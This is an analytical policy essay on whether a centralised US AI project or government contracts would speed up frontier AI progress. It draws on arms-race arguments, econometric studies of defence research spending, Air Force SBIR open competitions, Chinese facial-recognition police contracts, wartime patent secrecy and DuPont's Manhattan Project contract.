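Cowen and Epoch's researchers partly address different inputs. Pooling increases the computing power available to the largest project, but Cowen worries that a merged organisation would use it badly. If a merger gave the project a one-year head start, but the project then advanced 20% more slowly than competing labs would have, it would lose 0.2 years of progress each year and use up its head start in five years. At half the labs' speed, it would do so in two. These speeds are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one, but on Epoch's estimate a badly run project could still be ahead for a while.

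Bringing good researchers together doesn't guarantee good research. jhallard gives the example of Meta, which hired top people from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still hadn't caught up with the leading labs by early 2026. A forced merger would probably go worse, because the researchers wouldn't have chosen it. In jhallard's imagined government takeover, three or four crucial people leave within a month, and the reorganisation that follows slows down teams uninvolved in the government's request.

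Separate labs also invest in different approaches. OpenAI invested early in models that reason through a problem before answering, and jhallard thinks this still helps its results on mathematics and science. A single project might have made the same choice, but if it hadn't, there would have been no rival to prove its leaders wrong. A secret project would also lose the feedback from millions of customers that labs use to improve their next models.

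A merger would eliminate some of the losses caused by competition. Labs keep their discoveries from one another and use computing power on similar experiments. They also can't always use the best tools. jhallard mentions reports that xAI's programmers were using Claude until Anthropic cut them off. In a single project, everyone could use the best coding model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes, as a compromise, that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. Belfield argues that the partnership would be more legitimate and more secure than a project run by one state or by large technology companies, and less likely to provoke rivals. It would start with a pilot, invest more as the pilot produced results, and only then absorb the remaining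 projects.

That order seems sensible, but it postpones most of the gain from pooling until near the end. Belfield says building such institutions could take years or decades, so the partnership is not a way to reach Epoch's 2027 projection. Several governments would also have to agree on budgets, security and who can use the models, which would presumably add bureaucracy. Part of his case has also weakened since he first made it in 2024. He expected the largest training runs to become too expensive for almost any company, but a few companies now spend on that scale.

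A central project could also be slow on purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should set one up, but describes how to make one safer. A board of technical experts would have binding authority over the training of new models. Developers would have to show that it was safe to continue before each new stage, and both junior staff and senior leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to take so much of the chip supply that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute this. A project with those powers could have more computing capacity than any lab in history and still choose to advance more slowly than the labs do now.

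### Whether rivals would speed up

The estimates so far do not account for how other countries would react to a US national project. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. A national project could end the race among American companies, but critics fear that it would worsen the race with China.

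Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, argues that a country can create the race it was trying to avoid, and asks what a country that won by a year or two would do when its rival was about to catch up. A national project's stated purpose probably affects how strongly other countries react. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* objects to plans for the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning the ability to impose its values on everyone else. Chinese leaders would have more reason to respond to a project with that goal than to one that promised to share medical discoveries.

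Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as high-risk for war and for losing control of AI, but low-risk for misuse by criminals or terrorists, because fewer people would have access to the technology. They rate the risk of war as medium if development stays private. These ratings are judgements by researchers who want the world to be able to halt frontier AI altogether, and the ratings don't measure how China would behave.

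Rivals might also try to sabotage the project instead of racing it. Barnett and Scher compare this possibility with the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage discourages every country from rushing ahead. This strategy works only if countries can observe and damage one another's projects. Concentrating the nation's chips at one site would make both easier, so the project could end up slowing AI progress.

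Cowen responds that the race already exists. He argues that great powers have always competed over military technology and that slowing down would only let others get ahead. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Comparing AI to the bomb can make a race for one decisive weapon seem inevitable, but AI is also a commercial technology that improves in small steps and that many countries already use.

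Supporters of a national project can reply that a clear lead gives it time to be careful. When domestic labs compete, one that pauses to fix a safety problem may be overtaken within weeks. A merged project would face only foreign rivals. If merging the labs added a year to the seven-month lead that American labs held over Chinese ones in early 2026, the lead would be 19 months. The project could then spend six months on safety work and still be 13 months ahead.

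But China could also pool its chips, and Beijing's existing influence over companies and computing might make this easier. China has far fewer chips, but the head start from pooling depends on how scattered a country's chips are rather than how many it has. If the Chinese project also gained a year, the American lead would return to seven months, and both countries would reach each level of capability a year sooner than if neither had pooled. Nobody can calculate how likely China is to respond this way. It depends on what Chinese leaders believe the American project is for, and on whether the two governments agree on limits before it begins.

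## Statistical studies of defence research spending

The United States has never run a national AI project, and its contracts with frontier labs are too new and too small for a statistical test. But governments have paid companies to do military research for more than 80 years, and economists have studied how this affects the companies' own research spending. They call the effect crowding in if public money leads companies to spend more of their own on research, and crowding out if it displaces private research.

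### Private research after a rise in defence budgets

It is hard to tell whether public money causes private research or merely accompanies it, because governments often fund companies that would have spent more anyway. They also sometimes fund struggling industries, which can make helpful funding look useless. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) addresses this with an instrumental variable, something that affects how much public money an industry gets but is otherwise unrelated to its research prospects. The paper uses defence research budgets, which rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government.

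*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), an earlier working paper, explains the method in more detail. For each country and year, it predicts how much of the total defence research budget each industry will get, based on how the United States and France divided theirs the year before. If a country's budget rises by $1 billion, and aerospace usually gets 30% of such money and textiles 0.1%, the predicted increase is $300 million for aerospace and $1 million for textiles. If the country's aerospace companies then raise their own research spending by more than those in countries with flat defence budgets, the public money is a likely cause.

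The main data cover 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research, and the effect appeared within a year. The preferred estimate is 5.2%, but its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 9%.

A second dataset covers about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015 and records which received public money. A 10% rise in a firm's research subsidies raised its own research spending by only 1.2%, and the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The effect across an industry may be larger because research at one firm prompts its competitors to do more.

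The September 11 attacks increased US defence research, but they also gave aircraft makers reason to expect more orders, and those expected orders alone might have raised private research. Moretti and colleagues therefore checked whether other military spending, on ordinary procurement and wages, also predicted private research, and found that it did not. This makes their result more convincing but less relevant to many AI contracts, because buying chatbot licences is ordinary procurement. However, they also cite a finding by the economist Mirko Draca that increases in US defence procurement contracts were associated with more patents and research.

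### Why the 5% figure does not carry over to AI

The 5% figure comes from an elasticity, which compares two percentage changes. Its value in dollars depends on how much companies already spend compared with the government:

extra private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

| Setting | Private spending ÷ public spending | Elasticity | Extra private money per public dollar or euro |
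|---|---|---|---|
| US aerospace, 2002 | 1.2 | 0.518 | $0.64 |
| French firms, average | 7 | 0.119 | €0.85 |
| Industries in the 26 countries, average | 12 | 0.518 | $6 |
| Hypothetical AI industry | 1,000 | 0.5 | $500 |

Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion a year of their own money on research and the Department of Defense pays them another $100 million. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% increase in the department's spending, or $10 million, would raise private spending by 5%, or $5 billion. An increase of $500 in private spending for every extra public dollar is not credible.

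The example is fairly close to the real proportions. The four biggest technology companies plan capital spending in 2026 of about 260 times what federal agencies obligate under AI contracts in a year, although neither figure covers only research.

The elasticity does not apply to the hypothetical AI industry, where the government pays for 0.1% of research, because it describes industries in which the government was a substantial funder. Governments paid for under 2% of business research in Switzerland and Japan, and over 15% in the United States, Poland and Slovakia.

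The dollar responses in aerospace and among the French firms are a safer starting point. In both cases, public money led companies to add somewhat less than the same amount of their own. If a lab received the full $200 million under its 2025 agreement, spent it on research and responded like the French firms, it would add about $170 million of its own. That is less than 1% of the yearly revenue Anthropic was projecting in March 2026. If the lab received only the $2 million publicly obligated, it would add $1.7 million.

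Moretti and colleagues suggest three reasons why public money might lead companies to spend more of their own on research: it pays for laboratories and skills that a company can reuse, it helps companies that can't borrow enough, and what one company learns helps others. The leading AI labs already have the equipment and investors, so the effect on them may be smaller. A small AI company might benefit more, although the rough French estimates suggest that smaller firms add less of their own money than larger ones.

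The third reason also applies across borders. In the 26-country data, public research money in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. For example, more US defence money for chemicals would lead German chemical companies to do more research. Private research had no such effect, and in some comparisons it discouraged foreign competitors. Moretti and colleagues think this might be because publicly funded research is more basic or more often published. An American AI programme that published its results could therefore speed up research at labs in other countries. Work on a classified network would probably spread much less.

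### Higher pay instead of more research

A company's research spending can rise without any more research if its researchers become more expensive. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that much government research funding has this effect, because most research spending is salaries and the number of qualified people changes little when demand for them rises. Using pay data from a large US household survey, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The usual estimates of what research policy achieves may therefore be 30% to 50% too high, so a programme credited with $100 million of extra research may have produced only $67 million to $77 million.

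Higher pay also raises costs for companies that get no public money. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, which had to pay electrical engineers more because the government was paying for such engineers elsewhere.

Moretti and colleagues found that public research funding was associated with a large rise in the number of researchers and a smaller rise in their pay, perhaps because people moved in from other industries and countries. This is some evidence that the funding does more to add researchers than to raise pay, but it rests on simple correlations. When Moretti and colleagues used defence budgets to isolate cause and effect, most of the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

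Frontier AI is probably closer to Goolsbee's case, because the labs recruit from the same small pool of people. Current contracts are far too small to change those people's salaries. A national project with an Apollo-sized budget could, and some of its money would then go to researchers who would have worked on frontier models anyway.

### Defence research and productivity

Economists often judge whether more private research leads to results by looking at total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment can't explain. Moretti and colleagues estimate that if defence research spending rose by one percentage point of an industry's value added, the industry's productivity would grow by 1.06% a year instead of 0.98%. Actual defence build-ups are much smaller. US defence research spending rose from 0.45% to 0.60% of GDP between 2001 and 2004, and they calculate that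 this added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

A study of the whole US economy found even less benefit from defence research over a longer period. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each change, and set aside 46 that were responses to economic conditions, such as stimulus packages. They then estimated what happened in the 15 years after each of the remaining changes.

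Fieldhouse and Mertens found that an increase in non-defence research spending large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of research by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%, though the gain became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They put the return on non-defence research at 140% to 210%. For defence research, they found little evidence of a lasting productivity gain within 15 years, and their estimates of its return vary too much to be useful.

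Companies spent more on research after a defence increase, as Moretti and colleagues would predict, but the rise later reversed. Both findings could be right, because Moretti and colleagues measure the response after one year. Companies may have done research earlier without doing much more of it in total. That might still matter for a frontier lab, because reaching a result a year early could put it ahead of its competitors, but the change in timing would not permanently raise the rate of progress.

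Fieldhouse and Mertens offer several explanations for the weak defence result. Military research is often secret, which stops other companies from building on it. Defence money goes mostly to developing and improving products, while non-defence money supports more basic research. The benefits of defence research may also take longer than 15 years to appear. The first two explanations apply well to the 2025 and 2026 AI contracts, which mainly adapt existing models and often put them on classified networks. The Genesis Mission, which focuses on science, is closer to the kind of public research that has produced benefits.

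### The space race

Most of the extra non-defence money in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data went to NASA, yet Kantor and Whalley (2025), studying NASA's contractors in *Moonshot*, found no such productivity gain. They had to allow for the possibility that NASA had picked companies and places that were about to grow anyway. Their earlier draft (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) explains that they used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies such a programme needs. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already worked on those technologies, and compared them with other industries and counties from 1947 to 1992.

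NASA's budget grew about sevenfold after inflation between 1961 and 1966, and its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that the companies receiving this money grew by 35% to 50%, but neighbouring counties and other industries in the same county did not benefit. The contractors grew without becoming noticeably more productive, even by 1992.

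According to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The draft had estimated $1.60, so the figure evidently depends heavily on the method. But the draft found no local productivity spillovers either, which is the more relevant result for AI.

The two studies may have reached different conclusions about NASA partly because they cover different parts of the economy. Kantor and Whalley study manufacturing in large urban counties, so they leave out universities and NASA's own research centres. Comparing counties also misses any benefit that reached the whole country equally, and broad industry data could hide a large effect on a small new industry, such as the chipmakers that supplied Apollo. Fieldhouse and Mertens can detect nationwide benefits, but they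 can't easily separate NASA's contribution from that of medical research or other non-defence programmes.

Kantor's explanation is that the space race combined existing ideas and sped up their development without producing much new knowledge. That is a success if the government wants a particular capability soon. An AI contract could similarly bring a cyber-defence system or a translation model into use years early without changing the pace of frontier research.

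### Wartime research contracts

The strongest evidence that research contracts can change a country's technology comes from the Second World War. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities between 1940 and 1945, at a cost of over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the peak, almost an eighth of new American patents came from government-funded research.

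Gross and Sampat compared clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, by the share of their 1940s patents that came from contracts with the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Clusters with high and low shares had similar patenting trends before 1940. By 1970, those with the heaviest wartime funding were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with none.

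In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard ran the main radar laboratories, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the Second World War and then fell back to their pre-war level. They rose again in the 1950s, and by 1965 they were more than ten times that level. Gross and Sampat found that the wartime contractors and inventors did not account for the later growth. New companies started or moved in, and the clusters kept growing without depending on further federal money.

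The contracts also shifted American invention permanently towards electronics and communications. Radar made up 0.2% of US patents in the late 1930s but 6.6% of those from the wartime contracts. The office had chosen projects that would be of military value within a few years, with little thought of what consumers might buy later.

Part of the 40% to 50% gap could come from inventors moving between clusters, which would add nothing to the national total. But patenting in the funded technologies grew much faster in the United States than abroad after the war, so the country as a whole probably gained.

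The result is hard to apply to AI. Before 1940, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture, and there was no large private radar industry. Wartime contracts brought physicists into a field that few companies were working on. A contract with a frontier lab today adds to a field that already has hundreds of billions of dollars and most of the available experts. The wartime experience is a better guide to neglected areas of AI, where a government could bring in people and money that would otherwise stay away.

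### Slow effects in a fast-moving field

The five studies measure effects that took very different lengths of time to appear, and none of the studies measures anything like a model's score on a capability index.

| Study | What it measured | When the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | Companies' research spending, and productivity | Within a year |
| Goolsbee | Researchers' pay | While the supply of researchers is slow to grow |
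| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Productivity across US businesses | After 8 to 15 years for non-defence research; not clearly within 15 for defence |
| Kantor and Whalley | Manufacturing output, jobs and productivity | Output during the space race; no clear productivity gain by 1992 |
| Gross and Sampat | Patents, new companies and jobs | A wartime surge, a dip, then lasting growth from the 1950s |

Research spending is an input, and a lab can spend more without getting a better model. Patents are closer to a result, but a lab that finds a better way to train its models may keep the method secret instead of patenting it. Productivity also depends on whether businesses use a technology, so if a lab doubled its best model's abilities and no company changed how it worked, national productivity would stay the same. Productivity studies therefore measure the pace of adoption more than the pace of frontier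 research.

The time lags make the comparison harder still. Fieldhouse and Mertens could clearly see a productivity gain only after at least eight years. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow about 65,000-fold in that time. Eight years before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI's first GPT model was only a few months old. A contract signed in 2025 might still have effects in 2033, but the industry would be very different by then.

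Part of the historical delay would probably be shorter for AI. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, the government's stock of research peaked 8 to 10 years after Congress approved the money, because agencies had to spend it and projects took years to finish. A lab that already has computing power and staff can run an experiment within days of getting the funds. Companies can also adopt a better model through software they already use, whereas a factory may need new machines.

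The wartime contracts produced specific products much sooner than wider benefits. The radar laboratories delivered equipment during the war, but the lasting growth in local patents came only in the following decade. MIT claimed in 1946 that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years, though it was boasting about its own work. A government could reasonably expect an AI contract to deliver a particular tool within a year or two. The historical lags suggest that any effect on AI research in general could come too late to matter in the current race between labs.

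## Natural experiments on contract terms

Most research on defence spending examines what happens when a government spends more. Three other studies examine what happens when it changes its terms for firms: how tightly it specifies the product, how much data it shares, and whether it keeps the results secret. Each study uses a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control gave broadly similar firms different terms. The results matter for AI because a government that can't outspend private investors can still choose its terms.

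### Open and specified competitions

The US Air Force buys early-stage research from small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. In its conventional competitions, it describes exactly what it wants, such as a coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it began running open competitions alongside these, in which a firm can propose any technology it thinks the Air Force might need, often one the firm is already developing for private customers.

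In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) measured how winning an open or a conventional award affected a firm. An initial open award pays about $50,000 for three months of work, and an initial conventional award pays $150,000 for nine months. Winners of either can then apply for $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

Because better firms win more often, Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above and just below the cutoff for winning. Evaluators score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the budget determines how many of the top scorers win. If there is money for 100 awards, the proposals ranked 100th and 101st are probably about equally good, but only one of them wins. If firms just above the cutoff later do much better than firms just below it, the award is the likely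 cause.

The method would fail if evaluators could adjust scores to lift their favourites above the cutoff. This seems unlikely, because three evaluators score each proposal independently and firms don't bunch just above the cutoff. Firms on either side of the cutoff also looked alike before the award. The main estimates cover 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

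| Outcome by January 2023 | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 points | −8.6 points |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | +11.8 points | −0.6 points |
| At least one patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | −8.7 points |
| A patent that draws on unusually varied fields | 3.6% | +7.0 points | −1.4 points |
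| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | −0.7 points | +9.3 points |

Howell and colleagues treat the first row as a measure of military adoption, since the armed forces can use SBIR technology only by signing a further contract. The last row measures lock-in, where a buyer keeps returning to the same suppliers. Critics call firms "SBIR mills" if they depend on these awards and sell little to the military or anyone else.

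None of the conventional effects in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level. The lock-in effect is significant in a larger sample going back to 2003, but there it is only about 3 points. The open effects are clearer, though their size is uncertain. For military contracts, the gap between the two kinds of award is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 39. Howell and colleagues describe the rise in venture capital as 178% of the average, but their estimates work out to about 128%.

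### Why open awards did better

The cutoff makes winners and losers comparable within each competition, but it doesn't make open competitions comparable with conventional ones, because the two attracted different firms. Almost 10% of applicants to open competitions already had venture capital, compared with 2% in conventional ones, and more of the open applicants were in San Francisco, Boston or New York.

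To separate the effect of openness from the effect of attracting these firms, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Among these, an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 16 percentage points, although the effect on venture capital was smaller and less certain. They also used software to measure how much the proposals in each conventional competition varied, as a sign of how loosely the Air Force had written the brief. Winning increased a firm's patenting more when the brief was looser. Both results suggest that the brief itself affects outcomes, apart from which firms it attracts.

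An award of $50,000 doesn't pay for much research. Its main value is probably in helping a firm find a military customer, which the firm can then show to investors. The prototype awards, which average about $830,000, give investors another reason to be interested. The best-known winner is Anduril, which makes military software and drones. It got its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in contracts by 2023, but one exceptional success is weak evidence about the typical winner.

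A frontier lab gains much less from this kind of endorsement, because investors already know that large customers want its models. An open contract is therefore unlikely to speed up frontier research by attracting capital. It could still speed up adoption, since a lab may know of uses for its models that officials haven't thought to request. The Department of Defense's 2025 agreements with the four labs are already somewhat open, since they cover a wide range of uses.

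*How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same team in Microeconomic Insights, argues that open competitions suit technologies with low barriers to entry, interchangeable parts and an active civilian market. Software built on AI models fits that description well, but training a frontier model doesn't, because few companies can afford it.

The adoption measure also calls for caution because it counts any later contract worth more than $50,000, even if the firm sold the military something unrelated to its original proposal. SBIR has no classified projects, so the results may not apply to them. Rathje works for the Air Force, which helps explain how the team got access to unpublished scores but also gives the team some interest in the reform's success. Congress has already acted on the idea, requiring in 2022 that every part of the Department of Defense with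 an SBIR programme hold open competitions.

### Inputs that serve two markets

Government work can help or hurt a company's commercial products, depending on what the company can use for both. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, set this out in a simple model of a firm that sells AI software to the state and to private customers:

commercial products = F(government data, private data, shared tools, commercial staff)

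state products = G(government data, private data, shared tools, state staff)

F and G stand for whatever process turns these inputs into software. Data and tools appear in both lines because using them for one product doesn't use them up. The firm can train a face-matching algorithm on police video and then adapt it for shops. Staff appear separately because an engineer can't spend the same hour on both police and retail products.

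A contract that comes with more government data can therefore raise or lower a firm's commercial output. The data directly help the firm develop products, and handling them may also lead it to build better tools. But the firm may move staff to the state's project, and it may gather less private data because it needs less. Suppose the data let it develop four more commercial products and the better tools one more, while moving staff means two fewer. The firm would then gain three products overall. If the data were less useful or the contract more demanding, it could end up with fewer products than before.

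### Police contracts with more and less data

Beraja and colleagues used data on Chinese facial recognition firms from 2013 to 2019 to find out which effect is larger. These firms need huge numbers of images of the same faces from different angles, which the police have. One 2018 contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

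The sample contains 919 firms whose first government contract came from a police department or another public security agency. Beraja and colleagues classed a contract as data-rich if the local authorities had bought more high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident than those in the median area. Of these firms, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

The study compared each firm's software releases before and after its first contract, then compared the change between the two groups. This removes the effect of many other benefits of working for the police, such as income and prestige, as long as both kinds of contract provide them equally. China's subsidies and investment in AI firms also can't explain a gap between the groups if they reached both equally.

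After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than they would have with data-scarce ones, a gain of about 20% over their output before the contract. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.8 to 2.9. They also released 2.9 more products for government. So the data's benefit to commercial development outweighed any loss of staff to state projects.

The firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have grown faster anyway. But before the contracts, the two groups' releases followed similar trends. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for the value of the contract and the wealth of the area, left out Beijing and Shanghai, and looked only at firms working outside their home province, where political connections should matter less.

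The firms also wrote more software for storing and managing data after a data-rich contract, as the model predicts if working with large datasets taught them useful skills. Allowing for firms' existing strength in this software barely changed the main result. Beraja and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit probably came directly from the data or from algorithms trained on them.

However, they inferred firms' access to data from the number of cameras in the area rather than observing it directly. They also used a machine-learning program to sort products by intended customer, and it agreed with human classification only about 72% of the time, though stricter sorting gave similar results. A larger problem for judging the pace of AI progress is that a new product needn't contain a better algorithm. A firm could release separate programs for supermarkets and hotels that recognise faces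 equally well. The gain could therefore reflect wider use of existing abilities more than faster technical progress.

### Whether classified data could help a frontier lab

The Chinese result depends on the firm being able to reuse what it gets from the government. Beraja and colleagues point out that even if the law prevents a firm from copying police video into a commercial project, the firm could still benefit by reusing an algorithm it trained on the video.

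Firms probably couldn't use classified military data this way. A language model can memorise and repeat parts of its training material, so the government would have good reason to classify any model trained on secrets. The data would then improve only the government's version, while the staff who built it would still be unavailable for commercial work. In the earlier example, the firm would not get the four products from the data, so it would end up with one fewer product instead of three more.

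Some benefits could still reach the commercial side. If a lab discovers from the Department of Defense's test datasets that its model misreads maps, its engineers can write unclassified map exercises and train the next commercial model on them, without reusing the department's data. They might also learn how to run a model on an isolated network, which would help the lab sell to banks and hospitals. These gains are plausible, but probably smaller than what a facial recognition firm gained from access to millions of labelled faces.

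Data are also less likely to be the bottleneck for frontier labs than for facial recognition firms in China, which had few private alternatives to street-camera video. Frontier labs train on text, images and code from a vast range of sources, and an intelligence agency's files would add only a small, specialised part. The national laboratories look like a more promising source, since many of their datasets aren't secret. Beraja and colleagues suggest health records and satellite data as other areas where governments hold much of what firms need.

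Beraja and colleagues warn that sharing such data with one company might discourage new firms from entering the market and so slow the whole sector. An agency could reduce this risk by offering the same data to every qualified lab, although each lab would then have less reason to take the contract.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

The third study concerns government secrecy orders, not contracts, but the orders imposed a duty much like the one in classified work. From July 1940, the US patent office could require an inventor to keep an invention secret if publication might harm national defence. The inventor could not appeal, receive a patent for the invention, or sell or describe it without permission. Breaking the rule could mean two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications and a much larger share in fields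 such as radar and cryptography.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret inventions with ordinary ones would give the wrong answer. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) instead uses the end of the programme, when the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once on 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for years by then, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared the secret patents from each year with other patents from the same year and field, then looked at how the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

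Gross measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the original. Among firms without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime research agency, longer secrecy made it less likely that anyone ever built on an invention. For these firms, the gap in the likelihood of citation between secret patents and their contemporaries was 13 percentage points more favourable to the secret patents in 1945 than in 1940. He found no such effect for the agency's contractors.

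Most of the loss came from inventions that would otherwise have appeared within a few years. Patents filed three or four years after the original were less likely to cite it if it had been secret for longer, but the difference faded for later patents. Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work without causing the ideas to be permanently forgotten. But citations are an incomplete record because the patent office didn't begin printing them until 1947.

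Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross estimates that if all of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field became secret, it was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than if almost none had. The effect was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Small firms and firms without wartime research contracts accounted for most of it. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it is more likely that they changed their research, because large firms should have reacted more strongly if firms had mainly switched to trade secrets.

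To study commercial use, Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. This again looks like a delay, but the evidence comes from one company, and competitors may have sold similar products in the meantime.

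The policy largely achieved its purpose. Technical terms from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended. The policy may also have done little damage to American invention overall. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly before and after the war, though Gross had no good comparison group for estimating the total effect.

### Secrecy under an AI contract

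A classified AI contract would probably do less harm to follow-on research than the wartime orders did, because frontier labs already keep many of their training methods secret. It could still hurt a lab's sales, which depend on putting its discoveries into products for millions of customers. If a lab found a better training method during a classified project and couldn't use it elsewhere, the loss to frontier progress could far exceed the value of the contract. The classified agreements of 2026 seem mostly to avoid this problem, because they cover existing models that the labs also sell to everyone else.

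Gross's results for contractors are also mildly encouraging for labs that choose government work. Wartime contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they had a customer even when they couldn't sell to the public. A lab can negotiate similar permissions or ask for a higher price in return for secrecy, whereas an inventor who received a wartime order had only a vague prospect of compensation if the government used the invention. But the contractors included large companies and leading universities, whose resources may have protected them as much as their contracts did.

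### Combining the terms

Suppose a government wants AI that can defend public computer networks. It could describe the attacks it wants to stop and let an AI lab choose the method. It could also supply unclassified records of past attacks, let the lab use what it learns in other products, and classify only the weaknesses found in the government's own networks. The engineers' work would then also help the lab's commercial business, so the lab would have more reason to assign good people. If the government instead fixed the design, supplied only classified data and required every method to be kept secret, the work would be useful to only one customer.

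The looser terms also carry risks for the government. Records of attacks may still contain sensitive details after officials have tried to remove them, and a method that the lab can sell to anyone may eventually reach a rival state. Given an open brief, a lab would tend to propose uses for the model it already has, even if the agency needed something different.

These terms are likely to affect the adoption and direction of AI more than the pace of frontier progress. The Air Force and Chinese studies measured what firms sold, patented or raised from investors, and none of the three tested whether the technology became more capable. Most of the firms were also far smaller than a frontier lab. The median firm in the Air Force sample had about five employees, so one contract could change its whole plan.

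An agency could test the question more directly by varying the terms on purpose. There are too few frontier labs for a useful experiment, but many smaller AI suppliers. The agency could choose by lottery which suppliers may reuse government data in commercial products, then give all their models the same tests a year later. That would show whether reuse rights lead to better models or only to more products.

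## Crash programmes: the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed

In a crash programme, a government puts speed ahead of cost and offers companies whatever terms will get one urgent product finished sooner. People who want the US government to speed up AI often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Operation Warp Speed, which paid for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. In both, the government relied on private companies and took on much of the financial risk.

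### DuPont's one-dollar contract

The Manhattan Project needed plutonium, which had to be made in nuclear reactors that did not yet exist. In autumn 1942 Leslie Groves, the army general in charge, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run the reactors and the chemical plants that went with them. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a Department of Energy history, the company hesitated because the process went far beyond its experience and it was already short of technical staff. After a week reviewing the research, its engineers thought regular production might be possible in 1945 if everything went well, but they considered the odds poor.

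Groves sent DuPont a letter of intent on 1 December 1942, one day before the physicist Enrico Fermi produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The government had therefore committed itself before anyone had shown that a reactor would work. Under the cost-plus contract that later replaced the letter, the government paid DuPont's costs, protected it against losses and took all the patents. DuPont limited its fee to one dollar because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and it feared new accusations of profiteering. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the plant at Hanford, in Washington state, cost $350 million, and the government took years to pay the dollar.

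The fee probably mattered less to DuPont than some other terms. The company could leave nine months after the war ended, and its staff stayed on company salaries, which were about 1.5 to 2.5 times what government engineers or university staff earned for similar work. Those salaries are a precedent for paying private-sector salaries on a government AI project, which Tyler Cowen doubts a government would do.

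The government owned the Hanford plant and DuPont ran it. The army made similar arrangements elsewhere, including with Tennessee Eastman, which ran a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Department of Energy still works this way, with about 14,000 federal officials supervising more than 95,000 contractors. Today's AI contracts are nearly the reverse, since the company owns the model and the government pays for access.

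DuPont was building at Hanford by mid-1943 and had the first reactor running in September 1944, less than 22 months after the letter of intent. Two more were running by February 1945, and Hanford plutonium fuelled the first test explosion that July. The work went quickly partly because DuPont started building before the paperwork was complete. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* introduces an agreement that describes the whole plant, from the reactors to the chemical works. The government and DuPont wrote it in September 1943, after construction had begun.

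### Parallel bets

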